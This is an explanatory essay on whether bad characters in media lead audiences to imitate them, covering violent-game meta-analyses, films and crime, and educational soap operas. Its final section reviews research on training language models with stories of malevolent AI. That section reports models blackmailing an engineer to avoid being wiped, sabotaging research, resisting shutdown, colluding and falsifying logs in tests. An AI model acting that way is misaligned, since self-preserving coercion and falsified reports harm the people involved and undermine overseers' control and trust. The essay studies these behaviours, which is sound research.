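We can split young people into two equal groups by how many violent games they play. The table shows how many in every 100 of the group that plays more would be more aggressive than the typical young person, if both traits follow a bell curve and we treat each estimate as a simple correlation. If playing violent games and aggression were unrelated, the number would be 50.

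| Analysis | Estimate | Heavier players above the midpoint for aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues (2010) | 0.19 | 56 in 100 |
| Prescott and colleagues | 0.11 | 54 in 100 |
| Drummond and colleagues | 0.06 | 52 in 100 |

The results in the last two rows are close, but the two teams drew opposite conclusions. Prescott and colleagues wrote that violent games are associated with increased aggression over time. Drummond and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any correlation below 0.10 as too small to matter, because flaws in a study can easily produce one that size. Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele (2019) reanalysed three of the competing meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) and found that in all three, most of the effects were in the harmful direction and nearly all were small.

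A more substantial reason for the drop from 0.19 to 0.11 is that Anderson's figure includes surveys that measured gaming and aggression at the same time. Boys play violent games more often than girls and get into more fights, so gaming and fighting would be correlated even if games had no effect. Following the same people over time and controlling for their initial aggression removes much of this correlation.

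Journals also tend to publish experiments that find an effect. Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder (2017) found substantial bias of this kind in the experiments in Anderson's collection. After correcting for it, they estimated that violent games have a very small effect on aggressive behaviour in the laboratory. The surveys seemed largely free of it.

Laboratory measures make such a bias more likely. In the noise task, a researcher can score the volume or duration of the blasts, and can use the first blast, the average of all blasts, or only the blasts after a loss. Malte Elson has counted more ways of scoring this task than publications that used it. A researcher who tries several scores and reports the most impressive one will tend to find an effect even when there is none.

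One remedy is to settle the method before seeing the data. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) did this in a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the study begins. They surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. They used official age ratings to decide which of the teenagers' games were violent, and asked parents or carers about aggression, so that no one person supplied both measures. They found no relation between violent games and aggressive behaviour. A survey taken at one time can't show causation, but a sizeable harmful effect should normally have produced some correlation.

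The evidence seems most consistent with a small average effect that may be close to zero. The effect could still be larger for a minority, such as the boys who wished they were warriors. But most of these studies classify violence by amount rather than by who commits it, so they group soldiers, monsters, police officers and murderers together.

### Violent films and violent weekends

The small effects found with questionnaires and noise blasts don't show what happens to violent crime. "Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?" (Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna, 2009) compared daily cinema audiences in the United States from 1995 to 2004 with police records of assaults, allowing for the season, the day of the week and the weather. Audiences for violent films rise and fall sharply as big releases come and go. For example, millions of people saw *Hannibal*, a film about a cannibal who murders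 people, on its opening weekend.

Violent crime fell on days when more people watched violent films. For each extra million viewers, it was between 1.1% and 1.3% lower from 6 p.m. to midnight, and about 2% lower from midnight to 6 a.m. Dahl and DellaVigna estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no sign of an offsetting rise in crime over the next three weeks.

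During the evening, the main reason is that people sitting in a cinema can't be fighting in a bar. Dahl and DellaVigna attribute the larger fall after midnight, when the films were over, to drink. Violent films attract many young men who are prone to violence, and those who spend the evening at the cinema are more sober at midnight than they would otherwise have been.

Dahl and DellaVigna's study and the laboratory experiments make different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they might appear to. Experimenters compare people who watched a violent film with people who watched something else in the same setting. Dahl and DellaVigna compared going to a violent film with whatever those people would otherwise have done that night. A film could make its audience slightly more aggressive and still reduce crime if they would otherwise have spent the evening drinking heavily.

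The most violent films reduced crime, but by less than expected given how many violence-prone young men watch them. This shortfall is indirect evidence that the violence on screen provoked some aggression, though less than the films prevented by keeping people off the streets.

Their method can detect effects that appear within hours or weeks, but not slow changes over years of viewing, which Huesmann and colleagues were looking for. It also measures whole audiences, so it would miss a single person who copied a murder from a film.

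### Playing the villain

Unlike a film viewer, someone playing a villain in a video game decides when to attack and presses the button. If people copy characters partly because they rehearse being them, games should lead to more copying than films do.

In *Media violence and the self*, Fischer and colleagues (2009) found that people who played an aggressive game with a personalised character felt more aroused and more self-aware than people who used the default character, which made their responses more aggressive. In another experiment, people who played a game identified with the character more than people who watched a recording of the play, and those who identified more had more hostile feelings afterwards. Playing a violent game also led people to associate themselves with aggressive ideas more than watching did, and playing a peaceful game had the same effect for peaceful ideas.

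In "Know Thy Avatar" (2014), Gunwoo Yoon and Patrick Vargas had 194 students play a simple game for five minutes as Superman, as Voldemort (the murderous villain of the *Harry Potter* books) or as a plain circle. All of the students had to fight off enemies in the game. They then took part in what they believed was a separate study of taste. Each student tasted some chocolate and some hot chilli sauce, chose one, and poured some of it into a dish for the next participant, who would supposedly have to eat it all.

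Students who had played as Superman poured nearly twice as much chocolate as chilli, while those who had played as Voldemort did roughly the reverse. In a second experiment with 125 students, playing the character had a stronger effect than watching someone else play. How strongly the students said they identified with their character did not explain the results.

This is adoption in the strict sense, and few people admire Voldemort's morals. It is also odd, because the students hadn't done anything cruel as Voldemort that they could have learned from, and they hadn't seen cruelty rewarded. Yoon and Vargas propose that taking on a character's appearance brings to mind ideas about how such a person behaves, and that people then act on those ideas without noticing. Psychologists call this priming. Many well-known priming experiments from the same period have failed when other researchers repeated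 them, which is a reason for caution here.

The closest thing to a replication is the wider research on the Proteus effect, the tendency of people to behave in ways that match the appearance of the character they control. Rabindra Ratan and colleagues (2020) combined 46 experiments and found an average correlation between 0.22 and 0.26, which is larger than any estimate for violent games. But most of these experiments concern traits such as height, attractiveness or fitness, and they usually test for an effect within minutes. They make it more plausible that playing as Voldemort could influence what a student pours into a dish, but they don't show that it could influence what the student does the following week.

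Another experiment seems to point the other way. In "Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive" (2014), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues had some participants play a shooting game as a terrorist and others as a United Nations soldier. Other participants didn't play, but remembered either something they felt guilty about or something they didn't. Those who played as terrorists felt guiltier than those who played as soldiers. Players who felt guiltier also tended to give more weight to the moral concerns that the terrorist's actions violate, such as fairness and not hurting people.

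These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies had players do different things and measured different outcomes. Grizzard's players shot people for a bad cause, so they had something to feel guilty about, whereas Yoon and Vargas's players only defended themselves while looking like Voldemort. Grizzard's study used a questionnaire to measure how much players cared about cruelty, while Yoon and Vargas's measured how much chilli sauce they poured for a stranger. A person could care more about cruelty and still pour too much. To find out whether guilt prevents copying, a researcher would need to vary both the villain's appearance and the player's misdeeds, and measure what the players do.

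Players' guilt may not last, either. Grizzard and colleagues reported in 2017 that it faded when people played the same game over several days, and that they then felt less guilty playing a different one. Someone who has played a gangster for a hundred hours probably feels little guilt about the next robbery. They might have become harder to shock in general, or just stopped thinking of the characters as people. Only the first would be likely to affect how they treat anyone outside the game.

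Simone Kühn and colleagues (2019) came closest to testing this. Every day for two months, one group of adults played *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which the player controls three criminals. A second group played *The Sims 3*, a game about running a household, and a third didn't play. Before and after the two months, everyone completed a large set of questionnaires and computer tests of aggression, empathy, impulsiveness and mood. The *Grand Theft Auto* players became no more aggressive than the others, either right after the two months of play or two months after they had stopped.

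Only 77 people took part, about 25 in each group, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Prescott and colleagues estimated. It is still good evidence against a large effect, because these players had spent two months robbing and killing characters in a game that rewards them for it.

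## Can a bad character serve as a warning?

Some producers put a bad character into a drama to bring about distancing, by showing the audience how not to behave.

The best-known method comes from Miguel Sabido, a Mexican television producer. Between 1975 and 1982 he made seven soap operas that promoted causes such as adult literacy and family planning, according to *The Entertainment-Education Strategy in Communication Campaigns* (Singhal and Rogers, 2001). Before anyone writes a script, the producers agree on a list of good and bad conduct, such as sending a girl to school or keeping her out of it. A negative character then does the bad things on the list and suffers for it, while a positive character does the good things. A transitional character starts out undecided or in the wrong and gradually changes. Sabido considered this last character the key to the method, according to the Context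 Institute. He called the character the "doubter" because he or she raises the audience's own objections before being persuaded.

The method draws on Bandura's social learning theory, which *Pro-Social Observational Learning from Television Soap Opera Models* (Singhal, 1988) divides into four stages. In the first, attention, people have to notice the conduct, and an entertaining rogue helps them do so. In the second, retention, they have to remember it. A serial helps by repeating the conduct over many episodes, and a commentary at the end of each one can state the lesson.

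The third stage is reproduction, the ability to carry out the conduct. A negative character can show a husband what to stop doing, but it takes a transitional character to show him how to raise the subject of condoms with his wife. The last stage is motivation, which depends on what people expect to happen to them. The negative character's suffering should make his conduct less attractive, and the transitional character's success should make the alternative more attractive.

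The children in Bandura's experiments remembered even the conduct they had seen punished, so the theory doesn't predict that an audience will forget what a bad character did. A warning should therefore work only while people believe that they would be punished for it too.

### The truck driver and his wife

Radio Tanzania began broadcasting *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times") in 1993 to promote family planning and HIV prevention. Its negative character, Mkwaju, is a truck driver with girlfriends along all the country's major roads. According to UNFPA, the United Nations population agency, he spends his money on alcohol and presents for them while his subservient wife, Tunu, looks after their children and grows increasingly frustrated. Mkwaju eventually develops AIDS, and Tunu cares for him.

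Everett Rogers and colleagues (1999) evaluated the serial with a field experiment. According to the Communication Initiative's *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning*, seven stations carried the serial from the start, while an eighth, serving the Dodoma region, broadcast other programmes until 1995. The researchers surveyed about 2,750 households a year and collected records from 79 health clinics.

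The table shows the share of people who said they used family planning. The figures come from The Communication Initiative's *A Staged Model of Communication Effects*, which summarises a later paper on the same experiment.

| Group | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married women, broadcasts from 1993 | 29% | 39% | 41% |
| Married women, Dodoma (broadcasts from 1995) | 65% | 54% | 70% |
| Sexually active men, broadcasts from 1993 | 14% | 21% | 23% |
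| Sexually active men, Dodoma (broadcasts from 1995) | 29% | 19% | 47% |

By 1995, use among married women had risen by 10 points where the serial was on air and fallen by 11 in Dodoma, a difference of 21 points. When Dodoma got the serial, use rose there too. We would expect this pattern if the serial worked.

However, more than half of the 21 points comes from the fall in Dodoma, and the lack of a soap opera is unlikely to have made women there give up contraception. The respondents were volunteers, who tended to be better off than most Tanzanians and more likely to have a radio. If the mix of volunteers changed from year to year, the percentages would change even if nobody's behaviour did. The later rise in Dodoma could then be partly a return to normal, since married women's use in 1997 was only five points above its 1993 level. In another set of figures from the same evaluation, in The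 Communication Initiative's *Impact Data*, the difference for married women in 1995 is 13 points instead of 21.

The clinic records are better evidence because they don't rely on what people told an interviewer. In the first six months of broadcasts, the number of new family planning users at clinics in the broadcast area rose from 30 to 45 a month. In Dodoma it stayed roughly constant until late 1994. Dodoma was more urban, though, so the two areas might have developed differently even without the broadcasts.

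The HIV results are closer to Mkwaju's own story. In 1995, 82% of listeners said they had adopted some form of HIV prevention because of the serial. Of these, 77% had reduced their number of sexual partners and about 15% had started using condoms. About half the people in the broadcast area listened, so the 82% would be about 43% of everyone there. The Communication Initiative's *Entertainment-Education and HIV/AIDS Prevention* reports that the researchers' own estimate, after allowing for other AIDS campaigns, was much lower, at 16% of people in 1996 and 12% in 1997.

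Having fewer partners is the opposite of what Mkwaju does, so if the reports are accurate, this is distancing. But Mkwaju may not have caused it. The same listeners also heard positive and transitional characters, and a 30-second commentary after each episode stated the lesson. Nearly two-thirds of the episodes in the first two years also encouraged couples to talk and make decisions together. Nobody broadcast a version without Mkwaju, or one in which he stayed healthy, so the experiment can't separate his effect from that of the rest of the programme.

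Listeners' letters showed that they were closely involved with the main characters, but Singhal and Rogers report that only 1% of male listeners saw Mkwaju as a positive role model. A few more may have envied him without telling an interviewer. Identification with the negative characters also declined over the years, as we would expect if listeners were responding to the consequences Mkwaju suffered. But the audience was also growing, so the later listeners were partly different people.

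Some reviewers doubt that the serial changed behaviour at all. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, examined this experiment and a randomised trial of another drama and found neither compelling. Singhal and Brown favour such dramas, but in *The Entertainment-Education Communication Strategy* (1996) they concede that most of the research on them has weaknesses that make claims of changed behaviour somewhat suspect. The clinic records make it plausible that *Twende na Wakati* had some effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

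### The mother in *Hum Log*

In India, many viewers admired a character whom the writers meant as a warning. *Hum Log* ("We People"), a television serial about a lower-middle-class family, ran for 156 episodes in 1984 and 1985 and reached an average of about 50 million people. One of its aims was to raise the status of women. The mother, Bhagwanti, puts everyone else first while her husband and mother-in-law mistreat her, and the producers intended her suffering as an argument for equality.

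Brown and Singhal report in *Ethical Considerations of Promoting Messages Through the Popular Media* that 80% of women who watched the serial chose Bhagwanti as a positive role model. Many men wrote in to say that India needed more women like her.

The 80% figure may be too high, though it may also come from a different question than the one Singhal asked. In 1987 he surveyed 1,170 adults in and around Delhi, Pune and Madras and asked whether they had learned good behaviour from each character. About half said they had learned it from Bhagwanti, with no significant difference between men and women.

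| Character | What the writers intended | Said they learned good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bhagwanti, the mother | Negative: submits to everyone | 53% |
| Badki, the eldest daughter | Positive: works hard and makes her own way | 52% |
| Chutki, the youngest daughter | Positive: studies to become a doctor | 44% |
| Basesar Ram, the father | Negative: drinks and mistreats his family | 39% |
| Majhli, the middle daughter | Negative: fails at school and chases glamour | 33% |

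Oddly, 39% of people said they had learned good behaviour from the father, a drunk who mistreats his wife. Some may have meant that he taught them not to drink, in which case the warning worked. Others may have taken him as a model. Singhal's analysis gives a little support to this second reading, because viewers who thought better of the father were slightly more likely to say they had learned from him (a coefficient of 0.08). There was no such relation for Bhagwanti. Viewers were surveyed about 18 months after the last episode, and they weren't asked what they had learned or whether they had acted on it.

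*Hum Log Story* (Singhal and Rogers, 1991) describes how the film star Ashok Kumar closed each episode with 60 to 90 seconds of summary and advice. Many viewers still drew a different lesson about Bhagwanti from the one intended, probably because they already admired self-sacrifice in a mother. To someone with those values, her husband's cruelty makes her patience more impressive.

Brown and Cody (1991), in *Effects of a Prosocial Television Soap Opera in Promoting Women's Status*, found that people who watched more of the serial were more involved with its characters but no more aware of women's status as an issue. They point out that the women meant as good examples sometimes suffered for their behaviour. Social learning theory predicts that a viewer who sees an independent woman suffer may conclude that independence is a bad idea.

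Bhagwanti's case is less informative about villains, because she does nothing cruel and most of what happens to her is other people's fault. Her admirers disagreed with the producers about whether her conduct was wrong, rather than excusing conduct they thought was wrong.

### Archie Bunker's admirers

Archie Bunker, the bigoted father in the 1970s American comedy *All in the Family*, is a clearer case of bad conduct. He insults ethnic minorities and argues with his liberal son-in-law, Mike. Norman Lear created the programme to make prejudice look foolish. According to Cinema Scholars' *The Societal Reception of All in the Family*, the broadcaster CBS reported that most people simply enjoyed it and took no offence.

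Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach (1974) suspected that viewers were enjoying different things. They questioned 237 teenagers in the United States and 130 adults in Canada about their prejudices and the programme. Longreads reports that prejudiced and unprejudiced viewers both found it funny, but that most of the prejudiced ones didn't see it as satire. They took Archie's side, thought he won the arguments and saw nothing wrong with his slurs.

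Psychologists call this selective perception, the tendency to interpret what one sees to fit what one already believes. It is a particular problem for satire. Archie's punishment is to look ridiculous, but only to viewers who think he is wrong. A viewer who agrees with him sees a sensible man putting up with a foolish son-in-law. Mkwaju's illness is different because even a listener who envies him his girlfriends can tell that dying of AIDS is bad.

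Brown and Singhal go further and say that prejudiced viewers became more prejudiced because they identified with Archie. Vidmar and Rokeach's study shows how prejudice affected people's view of Archie, but it measured prejudice only once, so it can't show whether watching him changed it. The programme might have made some viewers more prejudiced, made others less so, or had no effect on anyone's prejudice.

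Singhal and Rogers use the term "Archie Bunker effect" for audience members admiring a character intended as a bad example. They write that usually only a small part of the audience does this. That was true for Mkwaju, but a large part of Bhagwanti's audience admired her.

### What viewers conclude about other people

A bad character can also increase the audience's prejudice against people who share a trait with him, which is neither adoption nor distancing. In the film *Joker* (2019), Arthur Fleck, a lonely man with a mental illness, loses access to his treatment and becomes a murderer. Damian Scarf and colleagues (2020) measured prejudice towards people with mental illness among 164 people before and after they watched either *Joker* or *Terminator: Dark Fate*, an action film about killer robots. Prejudice rose among those who watched *Joker* but not among those who watched *Terminator*.

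Both films are violent, so violence alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the films differ in many other ways, and the researchers measured prejudice soon after the viewing, so the effect may not have lasted.

The film could affect these viewers even if they didn't copy Fleck or want to. Someone who condemns his murders may still leave the cinema more afraid of a neighbour with schizophrenia. Condemning him could even increase that fear, because the viewer has learned to associate the illness with something terrible.

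Educational dramas run a similar risk. A listener who hears that Mkwaju got AIDS by sleeping around might have fewer partners, but might also decide that people with AIDS deserve it. Having Tunu care for him may help prevent that. In *A Radio Drama's Effects on HIV Attitudes and Policy Priorities*, Green, Groves and Manda (2021) describe a newer field experiment in Tanzania, which tested a two-hour version of a radio drama. Their results suggest that such dramas can make people want more local care for those with HIV. They did not test the effect of a negative character separately.

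### What makes a warning work?

People's existing values seem to strongly affect how they interpret a character. Vidmar and Rokeach found this in two countries, and the response to Bhagwanti fits the pattern. Brown and Singhal describe a more extreme case, taken from the missionary Don Richardson's account. When he told the story of Jesus to the Sawi people of New Guinea, who admired skilful treachery, they took Judas for the hero. Researchers can't assign people their values, so all this evidence is correlational. It also concerns what people thought of a character, not what they did afterwards.

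The best evidence that visible punishment discourages imitation comes from Bandura's laboratory, where young children copied an attacker less if they had been randomly assigned to see him punished. The Tanzanian results are compatible with the same effect in adults, but don't establish it. *Hum Log* suggests that a character's suffering serves as a warning only if the audience sees it as a result of the character's own bad conduct. Mkwaju gets AIDS because of how he lives, whereas Bhagwanti suffers because her family treats her badly, so viewers could pity her without finding fault with her.

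There is less evidence that a clear alternative helps. Among married Tanzanian women who listened to the serial and discussed it with their husbands, 64% adopted family planning, compared with 19% of other women. This might mean people change more when a drama gives them something practical to do, such as starting a conversation. But couples who already wanted contraception had more reason to discuss the serial. *Hum Log* also offered an alternative in the hard-working Badki, but about as many people said they had learned from Bhagwanti as from Badki.

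More recent experiments give firmer evidence that educational dramas can change behaviour, but they don't establish which characters are responsible. Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco-Olvera (2019) randomly assigned young Nigerians to watch either *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about HIV and relationships, or a series with no educational aim. Eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers were twice as likely to get tested for HIV, and sexually transmitted infections had fallen among the women. The effects were stronger in viewers who were more involved in the story. *Shuga*'s characters include both good and bad examples, so some viewers may have been following the good ones rather than avoiding the bad.

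## Do language models trained on accounts of malevolent AI behave worse?

Researchers can isolate a bad character's influence more easily in language models than in the audience of a drama, because they can train two copies of a model and give only one of them accounts of AIs that lie, seize power or resist shutdown. They usually measure the misalignment rate, the share of test situations in which a model picks or carries out a misaligned action. Suppose the rate is 40% in the copy trained without these accounts. A rate of 55% in the other copy would be adoption, 25% would be distancing, and a rate near 40% would mean no effect on average.

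Ordinary web text already contains AI villains and decades of argument about whether AI will turn on its makers, so adding more shows only the effect of a larger amount. To measure the effect of the usual amount, researchers have to remove such text from the training data.

### A prophecy that fulfils itself

In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that the amount of such text normally found in training data might be harmful. A model trained on many accounts of AIs with bad goals will learn to predict that an AI has bad goals. Post-training then teaches the model to act as an AI assistant, and where it leaves the assistant's character vague, the model may fill the gaps with what it learned from those accounts. Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment,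 because warnings about dangerous AI would have helped to produce it. He wanted developers to change how they train models and did not ask worried people to stop writing.

In an earlier attempt to find which training texts had most influenced a model's statement that it would rather keep running, a script featuring HAL 9000 ranked first. The second text had no AI in it and was about a man dying of thirst who watches a snake and is too weak to crawl away. This suggests that a model can learn to express a wish to survive from stories about people, so removing every AI villain from the training data might not remove the behaviour.

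Others doubted that the effect was important. In AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a group of forecasters argued that post-training influences a model's behavior much more than pretraining does. They pointed out that Claude 4 mostly acts like the helpful assistant its developer intended and not like the Terminator, and that it even seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, which is rare among fictional robots. Turner was also cautious, calling the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

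### Training models from scratch

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. These models are small by current standards, but their size let the researchers control all the training data, about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) per model.

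Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions used to measure misalignment, basing them on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can either give the successor the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

For 2,671 of the questions, Tice and colleagues used other language models to write documents about AIs in similar situations. The AI chose well in about 2,800 documents per question and badly in about as many. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which they held out to see whether any effect would spread to new situations.

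They then compared four models. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly portrayals of other intelligent nonhumans. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about misaligned AIs for one model and aligned AIs for the other, which made up about 1% of the total. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any post-training.

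| Training text | Questions matched to the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text plus misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

The misaligned-AI documents raised the rate by six points on the matched questions, a small increase given that thousands of documents had described an AI choosing badly in each of those situations. They made no difference on the held-out questions. So the model may have learned some bad answers to particular questions without becoming more inclined to misbehave in general.

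The aligned-AI documents had a far larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Tice and colleagues note that these documents often show an AI considering the misaligned action and deciding against it. Such documents include both the temptation to misbehave and a reason to resist it, while the filtered model had trained on very little of either.

The filtered model is the best evidence for Turner's hypothesis because it concerns text that people wrote. Without that text, misalignment fell by 14 points on the matched questions and 18 on the others. Ignorance alone can't explain this, since a model that guessed would pick the misaligned action half the time. But the filter flagged about 9% of all pretraining documents, including AI discussion of every kind. The improvement might come from removing stories about AIs like HAL 9000, or from removing safety researchers' descriptions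 of how AIs could deceive people. With so little information about AIs, the model might also have answered more as an ordinary person would.

### When the documents come, and what follows them

In those runs, Tice and colleagues had spread the synthetic documents throughout training. They also trained models with about a tenth as many synthetic documents, added either only during midtraining or in a short final stage after it. All the models then went through the same post-training, in which they learned first to imitate about two million example conversations and then to prefer the better reply in each of 270,000 pairs.

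The table gives misalignment rates on the held-out questions. After post-training, each model also had an instruction saying it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout training | 40% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 60% | 38% |
| Misaligned AI, final stage only | 68% | 38% |
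| Aligned AI, throughout training | 6% | 7% |

When the misaligned-AI documents came late in training, the models adopted the conduct described in them, even in situations the documents didn't cover. Post-training removed most, but not all, of the difference in behavior.

When the same kind of document appeared throughout training, the post-trained model picked the misaligned action about half as often as the model with no added documents. Its rate was also lower on the matched questions, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of early exposure to bad conduct represents it more clearly, which gives post-training a clearer target.

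That may be part of the explanation, but this model's misalignment had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the share of misaligned-AI documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so they trained only one of each kind, and some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

The effect of the documents also looks smaller beside the results of two public models of about the same size. Given the same instruction, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 picked the misaligned action on only 4% and 10% of the held-out questions, though neither was trained on these synthetic documents. Other differences in training can evidently matter as much as accounts of good or bad AIs.

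All these figures come from multiple-choice questions. A model that picks "resist shutdown" from two options has predicted what an AI assistant would do, which is different from actually resisting shutdown. Tice and colleagues chose this format because their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

### A stronger model and more realistic tests

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues describe training a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models, on the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues had published. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, another trained on about 340 million about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage.

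The researchers then trained all three copies to reason through math and coding problems, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the documents' effect.

As expected, of the three copies, the one trained on accounts of aligned AIs did best on the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, and the one trained on accounts of misaligned AIs did worst. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and even smaller on the held-out questions.

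The order did not hold in seven tests of the models' behaviour in chat. One test used real ChatGPT conversations of a kind that tends to produce deceptive replies, and another gave the model a chance to remove safety checks that were slowing down its task. The copy trained on accounts of aligned AIs and the copy trained on accounts of misaligned AIs scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The first did better in a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a benchmark of difficult decisions about human well-being in fields such as health, education and law.

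Both of these copies also did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test, and substantially better on the blackmail and well-being tests. Training on accounts of AIs behaving badly had apparently made the model less likely to resort to blackmail. Korbak and colleagues suggest that documents of either kind make alignment more salient to the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more readily.

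The comparison can't quite establish that, because it included no copy trained on 340 million tokens about something else, such as gardening. Extra text of any kind might have helped. Korbak and colleagues also say the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which would improve the scores without making the models any safer.

In their last tests, the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Some tests gave them chances to break rules secretly, and others set coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on accounts of aligned AIs did best at not colluding with another AI and not falsifying logs, and worst at checking a long document. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly.

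The documents affected which answers this model picked on questions close to their subject matter, but had little consistent effect on its behavior elsewhere. The researchers warn that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the effects might have lasted better if the documents had been added earlier.

### Why did Claude blackmail people?

Anthropic instead started with models that misbehaved without extra training on accounts of bad AI. In its best-known test, a model handling a company's email discovers that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the model could use the affair to threaten him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in up to 96% of trials, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short public account of the research. By May 2026, the company had also reported that every Claude model since Haiku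 4.5 scored zero on the test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers two explanations for the behaviour. Post-training might have rewarded it by accident, but Kutasov and colleagues think it more likely that post-training didn't cover enough. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no tools and no tasks to carry out alone, so it taught the model little about how to behave as an agent. They propose that, without this training, Claude treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in such a story would. They think Claude most likely learned from science fiction what to expect of such an AI.

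In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it did so significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a different, randomly chosen name than when the prompt called it Claude. Safety training had apparently attached good behaviour partly to the character of Claude, so it had less effect on an AI called something else.

This fits the science-fiction explanation, but also others. The name effect shows that the model behaves worse when it departs from the character its developers trained, but not where the worse behaviour comes from. A model could equally have learned from thrillers about people that someone with everything to lose will exploit a secret.

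The second kind of evidence comes from changing how a model predicts AIs will behave. Kutasov and colleagues took a base model (one without post-training) and trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were plainly fictional and weren't about blackmail or sabotage. After a round of general chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one that had not been trained on the stories.

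A larger dataset combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Training on it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Some of the stories described a character's thoughts as well as actions, showing an AI that sets boundaries, handles criticism of itself and stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure the psychological detail was necessary, and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

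So stories about good AIs can improve a model's behaviour, but it is harder to conclude that stories about bad AIs had made it worse. Similarly, if a man drank less after following a radio drama about a happy teetotaller, that wouldn't show that dramas about drunks had caused his drinking. Anthropic did not test whether Claude's blackmail would stop if stories about villains were removed from its pretraining data.

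In another of the company's remedies, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations had nothing to do with AI characters in stories, but they improved the model's behaviour as much as training on examples that closely resembled the tests, which took 28 times as many tokens. If training on such advice can stop a model from blackmailing, the good stories may have worked for some reason other than cancelling out bad ones.

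Anthropic has sometimes claimed more in public than its experiments show. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the blackmail came primarily from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments make that plausible, but they don't separate the effect of such text from the effect of the other pretraining data.

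### Is fiction responsible?

The experiments by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI don't show how much fiction contributed, because both used documents that mixed science fiction and plot summaries with imitation news and research. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed factual writing about AI as well as writing about fictional AIs such as HAL 9000. Anthropic tested fiction separately, but only fiction about good AIs.

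Tice and colleagues also tried fiction about good AIs. They added a cheerful, steadfast AI companion to stories such as *Huckleberry Finn* and trained a model on more than 5,000 of these altered stories. It did much worse on their questions than a model trained on the documents about specific dilemmas. Long stories spend most of their words on scenery, plot and other characters, and a friendly AI companion in them seldom has to decide whether to deceive its developers. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explained the AI's reasons, or because Claude is a far more capable model and could learn more general lessons from them.

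No published experiment seems to have varied only the fictional AI villains in a model's training text. *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories?* comes closest. It proposes asking models either to write a story or to predict realistically what an AI would do, with the situation described in either dramatic or plain language. If dramatic language led to more misconduct even in the realistic predictions, that would suggest that models follow a story pattern even when they aren't asked for a story. But the experiment would vary the prompt and not the training text, so it couldn't show where a model had learned the pattern.

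A more direct test would use one set of plots in which an AI turns on its makers. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the plots written as short stories, a second on the same plots written as news reports, and a third on the short stories with a human villain instead of an AI. Comparing the first two copies would show the effect of presenting the plots as fiction, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of making the villain an AI. Stories alone could plausibly have some effect, since *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training on stories about human characters changed how the Assistant behaved.

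### Why the three results differ

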